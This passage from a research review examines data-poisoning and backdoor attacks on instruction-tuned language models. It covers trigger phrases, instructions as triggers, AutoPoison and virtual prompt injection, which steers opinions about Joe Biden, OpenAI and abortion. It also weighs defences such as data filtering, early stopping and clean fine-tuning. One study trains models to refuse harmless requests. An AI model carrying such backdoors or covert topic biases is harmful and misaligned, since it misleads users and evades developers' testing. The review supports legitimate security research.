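Wan and colleagues' method doesn't need gradients, and the attacker picks the trigger phrase rather than optimising it. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) instead describes the method as using gradients for a computationally demanding optimisation of the trigger. A gradient does appear in the derivation, but the procedure uses only a model's outputs, and Wan and colleagues call it "gradient-free". The attacker needs a proxy model to score the texts, but not access to the victim's model, so the results are relevant to an outsider who can only contribute data.

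The scoring was less useful than its derivation might suggest. With 100 dirty-label examples, randomly chosen texts caused errors in 83.8% of cases on unseen sentiment tasks, compared with 69.2% for high-scoring texts. On unseen toxicity tasks, random texts caused errors in 37.7% of cases and high-scoring texts in 70.7%. The method's benefit is a more even effect across different kinds of task.

### Effects on tasks the attacker never touched

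For the main experiments, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned versions of T5, an openly available language model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They used ten sentiment and toxicity datasets with about 500 examples each and put the poisoned examples into five of them, so a hundred poisoned examples made up about 2% of the training data. They then tested the models on thirteen other datasets, including product reviews, tweets, insults and threats. In each, they inserted "James Bond" into negative texts and counted how many the model labeled positive.

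With 100 dirty-label examples, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabeled 92.8% of these texts, and its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. Other phrases also worked, even "this talentless actor", which must have appeared mostly in hostile sentences in the model's earlier training data. When the team made "James Bond" a negative trigger instead, the error rate was 81%.

Clean-label poisoning, which uses correctly labeled examples, was weaker. It needed at least 100 examples to be effective, and even 400 had less effect than 100 wrongly labeled ones. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 correctly labeled examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400.

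Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter one. Its error rate was already close to 100%, so the 11-billion-parameter model could hardly do worse. In the clean-label test, the smallest model mislabeled only 24.8% of the texts. Even that may overstate the effect of the poison, because Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues found error rates of about 20% for a phrase that was not a trigger, using a similar setup with newer models (*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, 2025).

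In a second set of experiments, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the trigger appeared. They trained the model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others from categories not in the training data. In the poisoned examples, they replaced the correct answer with either a random word or the trigger phrase itself. The trigger phrase worked better, lowering scores by an average of 39.3 points, compared with 20.0 for random words.

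When the trigger was present, the models often produced a single character or nothing instead of repeating the phrase. Their responses averaged 2 characters, compared with about 27 for an unpoisoned model. On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the unpoisoned one 46.2.

The effect depended heavily on how many tasks contained poisoned examples. The team spread a fixed total of 756 poisoned examples over different numbers of tasks. With all of them in two tasks, scores on the unseen tasks fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points that the unpoisoned model lost when the name appeared in its input. With 18 poisoned tasks, the drop varied from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs. With 36, it was always between 42.9 and 46.0 points. Using only five poisoned examples per task still gave an average drop of 38.8 points.

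A likely explanation is that the model can learn the phrase as a quirk of particular tasks when only two are poisoned, but a general rule fits the data better when 36 are. The attack thus exploits the variety that developers want in an instruction-tuning set, but the attacker must be able to contribute to dozens of tasks.

Model size had the opposite effect here. Scores fell by 36.9 points for the smallest model but by 25.0 for the largest. The paper's warning that larger models are easier to poison therefore applies to its sentiment and toxicity experiments, but not to this one.

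### Filtering the data and training for less time

Poisoned examples are outliers, so a model takes longer to learn them than the rest of its training data. Wan and colleagues based two defences on this. The first trains a model briefly, removes the examples with the highest loss (those whose labels the model predicts worst), and trains again.

They tested this on the 3-billion-parameter model with 100 dirty-label examples. After two passes over the data, removing the worst 6.3% of the training set, roughly 315 examples, eliminated 50 of the 100 poisoned examples. Retraining on the rest lowered the error rate on triggered texts to 35.2% but also reduced validation accuracy by 3.0%.

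Before any fine-tuning, catching half of the poison would have required removing 22.4% of the data. After six passes, when the model had learned the poison too, the figure was 53.2%. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no direct way to find the best time to remove data.

The second defence is to train less. Stopping after two passes instead of ten cut the error rate from 92.8% to 21.4% but lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%. Training for all ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate gave an error rate of 29.9% and lowered validation accuracy by 8.0%. Early stopping also weakened clean-label attacks. It looks like the best of these options, since 21.4% is close to the rate of ordinary errors that Sivapiromrat and colleagues measured. But it would reduce the accuracy of every model developers train this way, including those that nobody has attacked.

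### The instruction as the trigger

Xu and colleagues moved the trigger from the text to the instruction. Each example in a sentiment dataset might pair a review with a question such as "Is this review positive?" The attacker replaces the question in a small share of the examples that already have the target label, but doesn't change the reviews or the labels. The model then learns to give that label whenever it sees the new instruction. Some crowdsourcing projects ask contributors to write instructions for existing datasets, so a contributor might be able to carry out this attack with no other access.

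The team compared this attack with five that alter the text but keep the labels correct. The poisoning rate could be as low as 1%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models, on film reviews, forum posts with and without hate speech, tweets sorted by emotion, and questions sorted by type.

| What the attacker changes | Film reviews | Hate speech | Emotion | Question type | Average |
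|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: adds a rare word | 5.1% | 35.9% | 9.0% | 18.3% | 17.1% |
| Text: adds a fixed sentence | 13.7% | 52.6% | 15.7% | 2.7% | 21.2% |
| Text: changes style to biblical | 12.3% | 42.6% | 13.8% | 0.5% | 17.3% |
| Text: changes sentence structure | 29.7% | 64.8% | 30.2% | 58.7% | 45.9% |
| Text: learned words (*BITE*) | 53.8% | 71.0% | 45.5% | 13.6% | 46.0% |
| Instruction: adds a rare word | 6.7% | 40.4% | 8.7% | 35.6% | 22.8% |
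| Instruction: adds the fixed sentence | 48.0% | 84.6% | 8.3% | 1.7% | 35.6% |
| Instruction: replaces it with the fixed sentence | 63.4% | 84.9% | 30.1% | 84.0% | 65.6% |
| Instruction: replaces it with one by ChatGPT | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.5% | 99.1% | 95.4% |

Rare words had an ASR of around 100% in the earlier BERT experiments but only 5% on film reviews here. The earlier experiments used wrong labels, which forced the model to rely on the rare word. When a positive review containing "cf" is labeled "positive", the model can learn the label from the rest of the review and ignore the word. Lower poisoning rates probably also contributed.

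Xu and colleagues conclude that attacks on the instruction consistently beat attacks on the text, and suggest that instruction-tuned models attend more to instructions. Their figures support a narrower claim, that replacing the whole instruction produces large gains. Inserting a rare word worked only slightly better in the instruction than in the text, and replacing one word of the instruction with a synonym had an average ASR of 12.4%, lower than any of the attacks on the text.

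Replacing the instruction can also remove the description of the task, so even an unpoisoned model might make many errors. In one variant, the new instruction was an irrelevant question about applying for a PhD, and the average ASR was 80.4%. The main comparison gives no ASR for an unpoisoned model with the same instructions, so it is hard to tell how much of this figure is due to the poison. On the question-type dataset, however, the variant made the model answer "Abbreviation" every time, which would be a strange error for an unpoisoned model. The best result came from ChatGPT's instructions, which were relevant to the task, so this objection applies less to it.

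The backdoors also transferred to other tasks. The team tested the poisoned models, without further training, on 15 new datasets, with tasks such as sorting articles by topic or deciding whether one sentence implies another. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the original target label, even where that label made no sense, and they report high success rates. In a separate test, they poisoned each of the other three datasets with the instruction written for film reviews. Although that instruction was unrelated to tasks such as classifying questions, it worked better than every attack on the text.

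Attackers can target behaviours other than predicting a label. When triggered, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model produced a fixed toxic string in 93% to 96% of cases, and produced meaningless strings of characters about as often. Other models learned to abstain from answering.

A small part of the poisoned instruction can be enough to activate the backdoor. The team compressed or encoded instructions into strings that mostly looked random, trained models on them, and then cut off up to 90% of each string. The attack success rate remained high, probably because even a fragment of such a string is unlike anything else in the training data.

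Models already trained on human ratings were harder to poison, but still vulnerable. On film reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) was 96.5% for the base version of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and 76.3% for the chat version. On hate speech, the rates were 83.3% and 45.6%. Adding two clean worked examples per label to the prompt lowered the film review rates to 48.6% for the base version and 42.2% for the chat version.

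### Fluent responses without a trigger

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces AutoPoison, an attack meant to make a chatbot serve the attacker's purpose while still giving fluent, apparently helpful answers. Most of the attacks above instead make a model choose a wrong label or produce nonsense. AutoPoison uses a second language model to write responses that show the target behaviour, then pairs each response with the original, unaltered instruction to create a poisoned example.

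They fine-tuned OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 52,000 examples written by GPT-4. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of the examples (520 to 5,200). They tested the models on about 15,000 instructions that people had written for a different dataset. If the behaviour appeared in these tests, it had spread beyond the kind of instructions used for training.

In the first experiment, the target behaviour was to mention McDonald's. The share of responses that did so rose with the poisoning rate, and larger models were more susceptible. One response suggested a McDonald's-themed dinner party. Another gave a fluent but false answer that put McDonald's at the top of a list of famous Swedish companies.

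A cruder attack, which inserted the brand name at a random point in existing training responses, had less effect on the models. The poisoned responses were also less fluent, with an average perplexity of 7.38, compared with 4.86 for AutoPoison and 3.90 for the originals. AutoPoison hardly affected the fluency of the fine-tuned models. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the largest model's responses had a perplexity of 2.78, compared with 2.55 without poisoning.

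Shu and colleagues also tried other content, and an invented brand had the largest effect. Models also learned to reproduce a web address character for character while presenting it as a recipe or a video. Poisoned responses written by a smaller, openly available model were about as effective as those written by GPT-3.5. At poisoning rates up to 5%, LLaMA-7B mentioned the brand about as often as the OPT model of similar size, but the newer Llama-2-7B mentioned it less often.

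The second experiment trained models to refuse harmless requests. GPT-3.5 judged the responses, counting a refusal only if it gave a reason. AutoPoison produced varied refusals with reasons that suited the request. When asked for the largest US state, one poisoned model replied that it couldn't browse the internet. Training on a single standard apology instead made reasoned refusals rarer as the poisoning rate rose, because the apology gave no specific reason. The 1.3-billion-parameter model learned to refuse fastest, so vulnerability did not simply increase with size.

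AutoPoison has no specific trigger. The poisoned examples used randomly selected ordinary instructions, and the models were meant to mention McDonald's or refuse to answer, whatever the instruction was. The paper describes the aim as changing behaviour "in targeted situations", but neither experiment defines such a situation. The attack isn't a backdoor under Li and colleagues' definition, because nothing in the input controls the behaviour.

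This makes every user a potential target. But a developer who reads a few hundred ordinary responses has a good chance of noticing the brand name, even though standard benchmarks don't measure how often it appears. Later research on topic triggers, which confine the behaviour to chosen subjects, uses AutoPoison as a baseline.

### Position, missing words and synonyms

A model poisoned with a fixed trigger phrase might learn to respond only to that exact phrase in the same place, or to something broader. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested this mainly on a small FLAN-T5 model with 80 million parameters. They added "tell me seriously" to 181 positive film reviews, 5% of the positive class, and kept the correct labels.

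The table shows how often the phrase made the model label negative film reviews as positive, depending on where the phrase appeared in training and in the test. Without poisoning, the rate was about 10%.

| Position in training | Test: end | Test: start | Test: random | Test: after tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of review | 99.2% | 67.9% | 35.2% | 42.1% |
| Start of review | 91.6% | 93.2% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
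| Random | 69.9% | 68.5% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| After tenth word | 96.6% | 95.7% | 83.0% | 84.9% |

The model had learned the trigger's position as well as its words. A trigger that always came at the end in training lost most of its effect in the middle of a review, but one that came after the tenth word in training worked better at the start or end of a review. Raghuram and colleagues suspect that a phrase inserted mid-sentence clashes with the surrounding words. The ASR for random positions rose from 63.8% to 97.4% when they moved the phrase to the nearest sentence boundary in both training and testing, which supports this explanation.

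The trigger's position mattered more on unfamiliar data. The model trained on film reviews with the trigger phrase at the end also mislabeled 85.0% of negative restaurant reviews when the phrase came at the end, but 23.1% when it came at the start.

Parts of the trigger were mostly ineffective. The single word "seriously" had an ASR of 20.9% at the end of a film review, compared with 99.2% for the whole phrase. For another trigger, "Give your honest opinion", the word "honest" alone reached 51.5% and "opinion" only 10.3%.

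Synonyms worked much better. Replacing "honest" with "truthful", "sincere" or "candid" left the ASR on short film reviews above 95%, although the model had never seen these versions of the trigger. On restaurant reviews, "candid" managed only 66.7%, but the other two stayed above 93%. Raghuram and colleagues infer that the model represents these words in similar ways. But the unchanged rest of the phrase may account for much of the effect. Putting an unrelated adjective in the same place would help separate the two explanations.

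Searching for the exact trigger phrase would miss some inputs that activate the backdoor. The training data is easier to search. In a test with the one-word trigger "seriously", Raghuram and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in positive and negative examples. At the 5% poisoning rate, the trigger was the most unevenly distributed word. They then inserted the leading candidates into negative reviews and confirmed which one changed the model's answers. The method needed a longer list of candidates when the attacker used synonyms or wrong labels.

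Attacks with wrong labels also needed less poison. Twenty dirty-label examples, a poisoning rate of 0.2%, produced an attack success rate of 100% on all four review datasets. The clean-label attack needed a poisoning rate of 4% to 5% to reach a moderate or high success rate on film reviews.

### Triggers found with gradients

*Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm for choosing the trigger. It searches for a word or word fragment that, added to the end of many different inputs, makes the model more likely to give the attacker's chosen answer. The algorithm uses gradients to narrow down the vocabulary, then tests the remaining candidates directly. For film reviews, it selected "options".

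The attacker then adds this trigger to 40 training examples, about 1% of the set, without changing their labels. The table shows the share of negative film reviews that each model still classified correctly with the trigger present. The rare word used for comparison is "cf".

| Model | Without poison | Rare word | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 96.5% | 3.1% | 16.1% |
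| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 96.1% | 17.3% | 2.9% |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion | 94.5% | 97.6% | 8.0% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 96.1% | 96.1% | 7.5% |

According to the paper's text, the learned trigger caused the largest drops in performance, but the rare word "cf" did more damage to the smaller LLaMA2 model. The learned trigger's main advantage is that it worked on all four models, while "cf" had no harmful effect on either version of FLAN-T5.

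This attack requires more access than Wan and colleagues assumed, since the attacker must query the victim model for losses and gradients. In practice, an attacker might be able to use a related public model instead, because a trigger learned on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 also worked on the larger LLaMA2 model. Qiang and colleagues report such transfer only within a model family.

They also argue that one ordinary word barely disturbs the text and so escapes ONION, which looks for out-of-place words. Their results are mixed. ONION failed to restore normal accuracy on film reviews for three of the four models, but for the larger LLaMA2 it raised accuracy on negative reviews from 0.9% to 93.0%. It also raised the accuracy of all four models from 20% or less to at least 85% on a dataset of requests sorted by subject.

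### Several triggers in one model

Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested whether backdoors interfere with one another. They poisoned three models, each with 2 or 3 billion parameters, using the triggers "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", first separately and then together. Each trigger had 150 dirty-label examples, a poisoning rate of about 3%, so the three together made up about 9% of the data. The attack success rate for each trigger changed by less than 2 percentage points when the others were present. A developer who finds one trigger therefore can't assume it is the only one.

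They then chose additional triggers by how close their embeddings were to those of "James" and "Bond". Among the closest were "Jim Bar" and "John Land". Training on such neighbours hardly changed the ASR for "James Bond" itself, but it made the backdoor respond to much looser versions of the phrase:

| Input to the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model | Trained on "James Bond" only | With close neighbours | With distant neighbours |
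|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| "James" alone | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| One word between the two names | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Twenty words between them | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

The models with neighbouring triggers had three times as much poison as the model with one trigger, but the extra poison doesn't explain the difference, because distant neighbours added as much and had little effect. In the single-trigger model, separating the names by 20 words reduced the ASR to about that of "James" alone. In the models with close neighbours, the separated names still had a higher ASR than "James" alone, so these models were evidently combining the names across the gap.

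The paper presents this breadth as an added danger. The breadth also makes the backdoor easier to notice, as common trigger words do, because "James" alone makes the model mislabel 71% of negative texts. The team measured ordinary errors with "Tom Jerry", which contains neither name, so that test wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Whether clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor

Many developers download a model that someone else has already fine-tuned and train it further on their own data. Xu and colleagues found that this offered little protection against poisoned instructions. They poisoned models on one of their four datasets and then fine-tuned them on clean data from another. The attack success rate stayed above 95% in most of the twelve combinations. They write that it did not fall significantly in any of them, but this is too strong. The rate fell from 99.3% to 78.9% when a model poisoned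 on film reviews was trained on hate speech, and from 88.5% to 73.9% when one poisoned on tweets was trained on film reviews, though both models would still be very useful to an attacker.

Raghuram and colleagues got a different result with the trigger "tell me seriously". After fine-tuning on 20,000 clean restaurant reviews, the ASR fell from 85.0% to 11.1% on restaurant reviews and from 77.5% to 12.8% on product reviews. On the short film reviews that had contained the poison, it fell only from 99.2% to 86.4%, and it was still 52.9% after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean restaurant reviews. They suggest that the model had learned the trigger partly in combination with words typical of the poisoned dataset, which the restaurant reviews might not contain.

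Qiang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean samples from the datasets they had poisoned. This restored accuracy on negative film reviews to at least 95.7% in all four models. Their other defence, putting clean worked examples in the prompt, helped only the LLaMA2 models and had almost no effect on FLAN-T5.

Clean training may mainly remove a backdoor's effect on the kind of data it covers, which would reconcile these results. This is only a plausible reading, because the three experiments also differ in their triggers, models and amounts of clean data. Similarity between the clean and poisoned data can't be the whole explanation, since BERT models in Qi and colleagues' experiments kept their rare-word backdoors through clean fine-tuning.

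Sivapiromrat and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned model by retraining only part of it. They compared the weights of clean and poisoned versions and found the largest differences in the embeddings and in the MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately. They reset selected parts to their values before fine-tuning and retrained them on clean data. Doing this for all MLP layers, about 66% of the parameters, lowered the average ASR from 90.3% to 26.8%. Including the embeddings lowered it to 23.0%, close to the 22.6% of a fully retrained model. Retraining the embeddings alone left it at 86.6%.

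The clean data in this experiment was the original training set without the poisoned examples. A developer who could produce that set would already know which examples to remove, and could fine-tune the original model again. The partial method would save some computation but wouldn't help with the harder problem of finding the poisoned examples.

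## Topics as triggers and the virtual prompt injection attack, 2023

An attacker who wants to influence strangers, such as voters asking a chatbot about a politician, gains little from a trigger phrase like "tell me seriously" because few of them will type it. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a scenario trigger, the topic of the request. In their experiments, any question about Joe Biden could activate the backdoor, and they built similar backdoors for OpenAI, abortion and Python programming.

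### Biased summaries, 2021

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) had already tied a bias to a name in *Spinning Language Models*. They trained models that summarised most news articles normally but gave positive summaries of any article containing a chosen name. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can produce one that is both accurate and flattering, whereas a backdoored sentiment classifier has to be wrong when the trigger appears because a review has only one correct label. They call their backdoor "semantic", meaning that it works on articles the attacker has neither written nor altered.

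Their attacker controlled the training and used a separate sentiment classifier's scores of the summaries to push the summariser towards favourable wording. On BBC articles with the trigger word "Bolshevik", the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3%. The summaries' standard word-overlap score against human-written ones fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. Some summaries stayed negative because no coherent summary of the events in the article could be positive.

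Poisoning only the data was harder. The attacker needed many positive summaries of articles containing the name, and writing them required the kind of model the attack was meant to produce. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had their biased model write 79,960 summaries and added them to 204,045 clean examples, making about 28% of the data poisoned. A new model trained on this mixture gave positive summaries 53.7% of the time. Two years later, attackers could instead use instruction-following models to write slanted text on any subject.

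### An instruction the user never typed

Virtual prompt injection has a short definition. Let *T* again be the set of requests that fit the trigger scenario, *p* the virtual prompt (the attacker's hidden instruction), and ⊕ the joining of two texts. For a request *x*, the attacker wants the model *M* to behave as follows:

- *M*(*x*) = a response to *x* ⊕ *p*, if *x* belongs to *T*;
- *M*(*x*) = a response to *x*, otherwise.

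Suppose *T* contains all requests about Joe Biden and *p* is "Describe Joe Biden negatively." A user who asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan then gets the answer the model would have given if *p* had been added to the request. The virtual prompt does not appear in the user's request or anywhere in the training data.

The model has to infer *p* from its effects. A second model, the teacher, answers requests about the topic with *p* attached. The attacker removes *p* and pairs each answer with the original request. Fine-tuning then lowers the loss

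*L* = −Σ ln P(*r*ᵢ | *t*ᵢ),

where *t*ᵢ is a request and *r*ᵢ its answer. Since the teacher was really answering *t*ᵢ ⊕ *p*, the model that best predicts these answers is one that treats *t* as the teacher treats *t* ⊕ *p*. A single critical answer about health care could have many explanations. Several hundred answers about different aspects of Biden's career have little in common except the man and the critical tone, so the easiest way to predict them all is to connect the two.

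The clean examples limit the behaviour to the trigger topic, because they show normal answers to everything else. They did little to counter the behaviour on the topic itself, since only 7 of the roughly 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset mention Joe Biden.

The mechanism does not require *p* to be harmful. Yan and colleagues also tried "Let's think step by step", a prompt that makes models write out their reasoning, with school maths problems as the scenario. Accuracy on new problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, and the average answer grew from about 19 words to 69. Training on the same kind of problems with ordinary answers raised accuracy only to 6.1%, so the gain came from the reasoning in the answers rather than from the extra maths problems.

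### Steering opinions about three topics

For the main experiments, the team replaced 520 of Alpaca's examples with poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 1%, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting dataset. The virtual prompt was an instruction to change the tone subtly, and only where appropriate. The test used 200 new requests per topic, none close in wording to those used for training. The table gives the share of answers that ChatGPT judged negative towards the topic.

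| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Alpaca with extra clean examples on the topic | 0.5% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| Clean Alpaca, prompt added openly to each request | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca poisoned with AutoPoison | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca poisoned with virtual prompt injection | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| Teacher model, prompt added openly | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

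The poisoned model had never been shown the instruction, yet it followed it more faithfully than the clean model did when given the instruction explicitly. Alpaca 7B was poor at obeying explicit requests about tone, but it could imitate several hundred examples of a stronger model obeying them.

AutoPoison, the attack that pairs slanted answers with ordinary instructions, did much worse with the same number of examples. Few ordinary instructions concern Joe Biden, so the model learns nothing about him from most of the examples. The comparison is slightly unfair, since AutoPoison was designed to change a model's behaviour on every request, but it shows that poisoning requests on the chosen topic is far more effective than poisoning the same number of requests on random topics.

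Abortion was the hardest topic to steer, and OpenAI the easiest. Yan and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains this, because a model's view of an unfamiliar subject is easier to override, and the web contains decades of argument about abortion but much less about OpenAI. The bottom row of the table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that Alpaca may have learned all the bias in its training answers. On all three topics, the poisoned model came within 5 percentage points of its teacher, which gave negative answers about abortion only 34% of the time.

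The results for a positive virtual prompt fit this second reading better. Positive answers about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73.0%, a larger change than the negative prompt produced, and the teacher reached 83.5%. If long exposure to the debate had fixed how the model answers questions about abortion, both prompts should have had little effect. For Biden and OpenAI, about 82% of the clean model's answers were already positive, which left little room for an increase. The poisoned models reached 93.0% for Biden and 97.0% for OpenAI.

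With the negative prompt, GPT-4's average quality rating for answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. The teacher's rating fell by about as much when it was given the same prompt explicitly, so the drop seems to come from the bias itself rather than from damage done by the training. Many of the answers would still pass as balanced. For example, when asked about Biden's position on gun violence, the poisoned model listed his proposals and then added that "many critics" thought they did not go far enough.

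### A harmless marker in Python code

In another experiment, the virtual prompt was an instruction to add a line that prints a harmless word to any Python code the model wrote. The poisoned model added the line in 39.6% of 164 programming problems. The clean model never added it unprompted, and did so in 6.1% of problems when explicitly given the instruction. AutoPoison had no effect. The poisoned model solved 12.8% of the problems and the clean one 9.8%, so the inserted line did not make the code worse.

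This time the student inserted the line far less often than its teacher, which did so in 95.7% of cases when told to. Yan and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The training examples asked for whole programs, while the test asked the model to complete unfinished ones. The line could also go almost anywhere in the code, so the model had no fixed position to learn. Finally, the line had nothing to do with the request, so the model may have treated it as noise. A critical tone avoids the last two problems because it fits the subject and can affect the entire answer.

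Alpaca also contains 131 clean Python examples, which weaken the effect of the poisoned ones. With 260 poisoned examples, the line appeared in 17.1% of answers, and this rose to 29.3% when the team left out the clean examples.

### How narrowly the model learned the topic

The team tested nine contrast topics for each of the three attack topics to find out, for example, whether a model poisoned against Joe Biden also gave more negative answers about other politicians. They compared embeddings to measure how close each contrast topic was to its attack topic. The table shows two of the closest for each attack topic, again with the share of negative answers.

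| Poisoned topic | Contrast topic | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Kamala Harris | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Joe Biden | Donald Trump | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI | DeepMind | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| OpenAI | SpaceX | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Abortion | Euthanasia | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| Abortion | Gun control | 5.2% | 4.7% |

DeepMind's increase of 5.3 points was the largest among the 27 contrast topics, and with about 200 questions per topic, even that could be chance. Topics closer to the trigger tended to shift slightly more. For code, the contrast topic was Java, where the marker appeared in 3.0% of answers. A developer who tested the poisoned model on a wide range of politicians and companies would have found nothing unusual unless the list included the targeted name.

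The tests do not show what the model had learned to recognise. The published requests about Biden, OpenAI and abortion all name the topic, and the programming problems contain the word "Python". A model that reacted only to the word "Biden" would do as well on the Biden requests as one that recognised the man. Requests that referred to him only as the 46th president would distinguish the two. The maths experiment is better evidence for a trigger based on meaning, because a problem about duck eggs and one about DVD sales share no keyword, but the model may have reacted to the question-and-answer layout that all the problems shared.

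Yan and colleagues call their attack targeted poisoning because the trigger is part of the core meaning of the request, which also makes the backdoor harder to test for. A tester can check a rare-word trigger such as "cf" by deleting it from a film review and seeing whether the label changes. Deleting Joe Biden from a question about him would change the question, so the tester has to compare the answer with something else, such as the same model's answers about other people or another model's answers about him.

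### Amount of poison and size of model

Twenty-six poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%, and 52 examples raised it to 40%. Beyond that, more poison added little, as 260 and 520 examples both gave 44.5% and 1,040 gave no further increase. The code marker needed much more poison, beginning to appear at around 260 examples and levelling off at 1,040.

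The test itself partly explains the early ceiling. Some requests leave no room for criticism, such as one asking which president Biden served under as vice president or one asking for his key achievements. A rate of 44.5% therefore doesn't mean that the backdoor failed more than half the time.

Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to poison. When the team retrained all the weights, the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca was about as easy to make negative about a topic as the 7-billion-parameter one, but it inserted the code marker less often. The team had the resources to test larger models only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. The table shows negative answers at a poisoning rate of 1%.

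| Parameters | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.0% | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 13 billion | 35.5% | 56.5% | 16.5% |
| 30 billion | 39.0% | 65.5% | 21.0% |
| 65 billion | 40.5% | 72.5% | 28.0% |

The increase for Biden is small enough to be chance, but the results for all three topics increased between the smallest and largest models. The results for the clean models hardly changed with size.

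Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of model size more thoroughly in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, testing 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. One of their three datasets mixed passages from books with up to 100 hostile answers to questions about Biden, for 5,000 examples in total. It simulated accidental poisoning, in which a company trains on news articles without noticing that they are slanted. Across the experiments, larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour faster, though the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also learned a significant bias through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which blocked the poisoned GPT-4o mini. The test questions were all about Biden, so they provide little evidence about whether the bias stayed confined to him.

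### Later tests on other models

Alpaca was a weak model even in 2023, so repeating the attack on other models is valuable. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, on 100 critical question-and-answer pairs about an unnamed public figure and 100 balanced pairs on other subjects. The models gave negative answers to between 73% and 88% of new questions about the figure, while most of their answers on other subjects were positive.

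The hundred examples made up half of the training data, so the experiment is weak evidence of the effect they would have in a set of 50,000. The comparison with other subjects also doesn't show how the models described this person before the poisoning. In a separate audit of models that the team had not poisoned, Llama 3.1 already stood out for its negative treatment of the same person.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the virtual prompt injection attack on Llama 2 chat models, using the original three topics. Their attacker is the company that builds the model, which can poison as much of the data as it likes. Yan and colleagues had raised this possibility in a footnote, noting that such a company might prefer a backdoor to a hidden system prompt because users could extract the prompt.

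GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the unpoisoned model averaged 0.13. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the negative backdoor raised this to 0.45 for Biden, 0.51 for OpenAI and 0.25 for abortion. When all the training data was poisoned, the scores were 0.44, 0.49 and 0.24. Most attacks in the paper became stronger as the share of poison grew, but these scores stayed flat, as Alpaca's did above a few hundred examples. The topics also ranked in the same order as in 2023.

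Das and colleagues also trained models on slanted answers that Llama 2 had written itself. At the 5% rate, this attack barely worked, scoring 0.13 for Biden and 0.15 for OpenAI. The researchers suspect that virtual prompt injection did better because GPT-4 had written its training answers. This fits the Alpaca results, where the strength of the bias depended on the teacher, but the comparison is not conclusive because the two attacks also differed in other ways.

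Positive backdoors hardly worked, with scores of 0.10 to 0.12. The paper suggests this was because Llama 2 was already favourable to the topics and assigned a lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, which would make the positive answers harder to learn. The scale may also have hidden an effect. It runs from no negativity to extreme negativity, so a backdoor that turned neutral answers into glowing ones could leave the score at 0.

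### Relying on a model as the judge

ChatGPT rated the sentiment of Alpaca's responses towards the topic from −5 to +5. Any score below zero counted as negative, so a mildly critical response counted the same as a harsh attack.

The judge also measured tone, which isn't the same as bias. One test question asked whether OpenAI had been involved in any controversial research. The clean model and the model poisoned to be negative both scored −3, so both answers counted as negative even though the question had asked for controversies. Comparing the two models corrects for this on average, provided that the judge scores their answers by the same standard.

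A more serious weakness of quality ratings is that they can be high even when an answer contains a factual error. The clean model's answer to that question included the false claim that OpenAI had released a robot called "GPT-3" in 2020, yet GPT-4 gave the answer 8 out of 10. A judge that misses such an error would probably also miss a false statement planted by an attacker, so a steady quality score is poor evidence that a poisoned model's answers are accurate.

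Das and colleagues warn that judge models may favour longer answers or text resembling their own, and recommend checking the scores against human readers. Yan and colleagues read some of the answers and found the bias hard to spot without consulting other sources, but they inspected the answers informally and knew what to look for. A count of negative answers doesn't show whether any of them would change a reader's opinion, a question Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left to future studies with human participants.

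### Filtering the training data by quality

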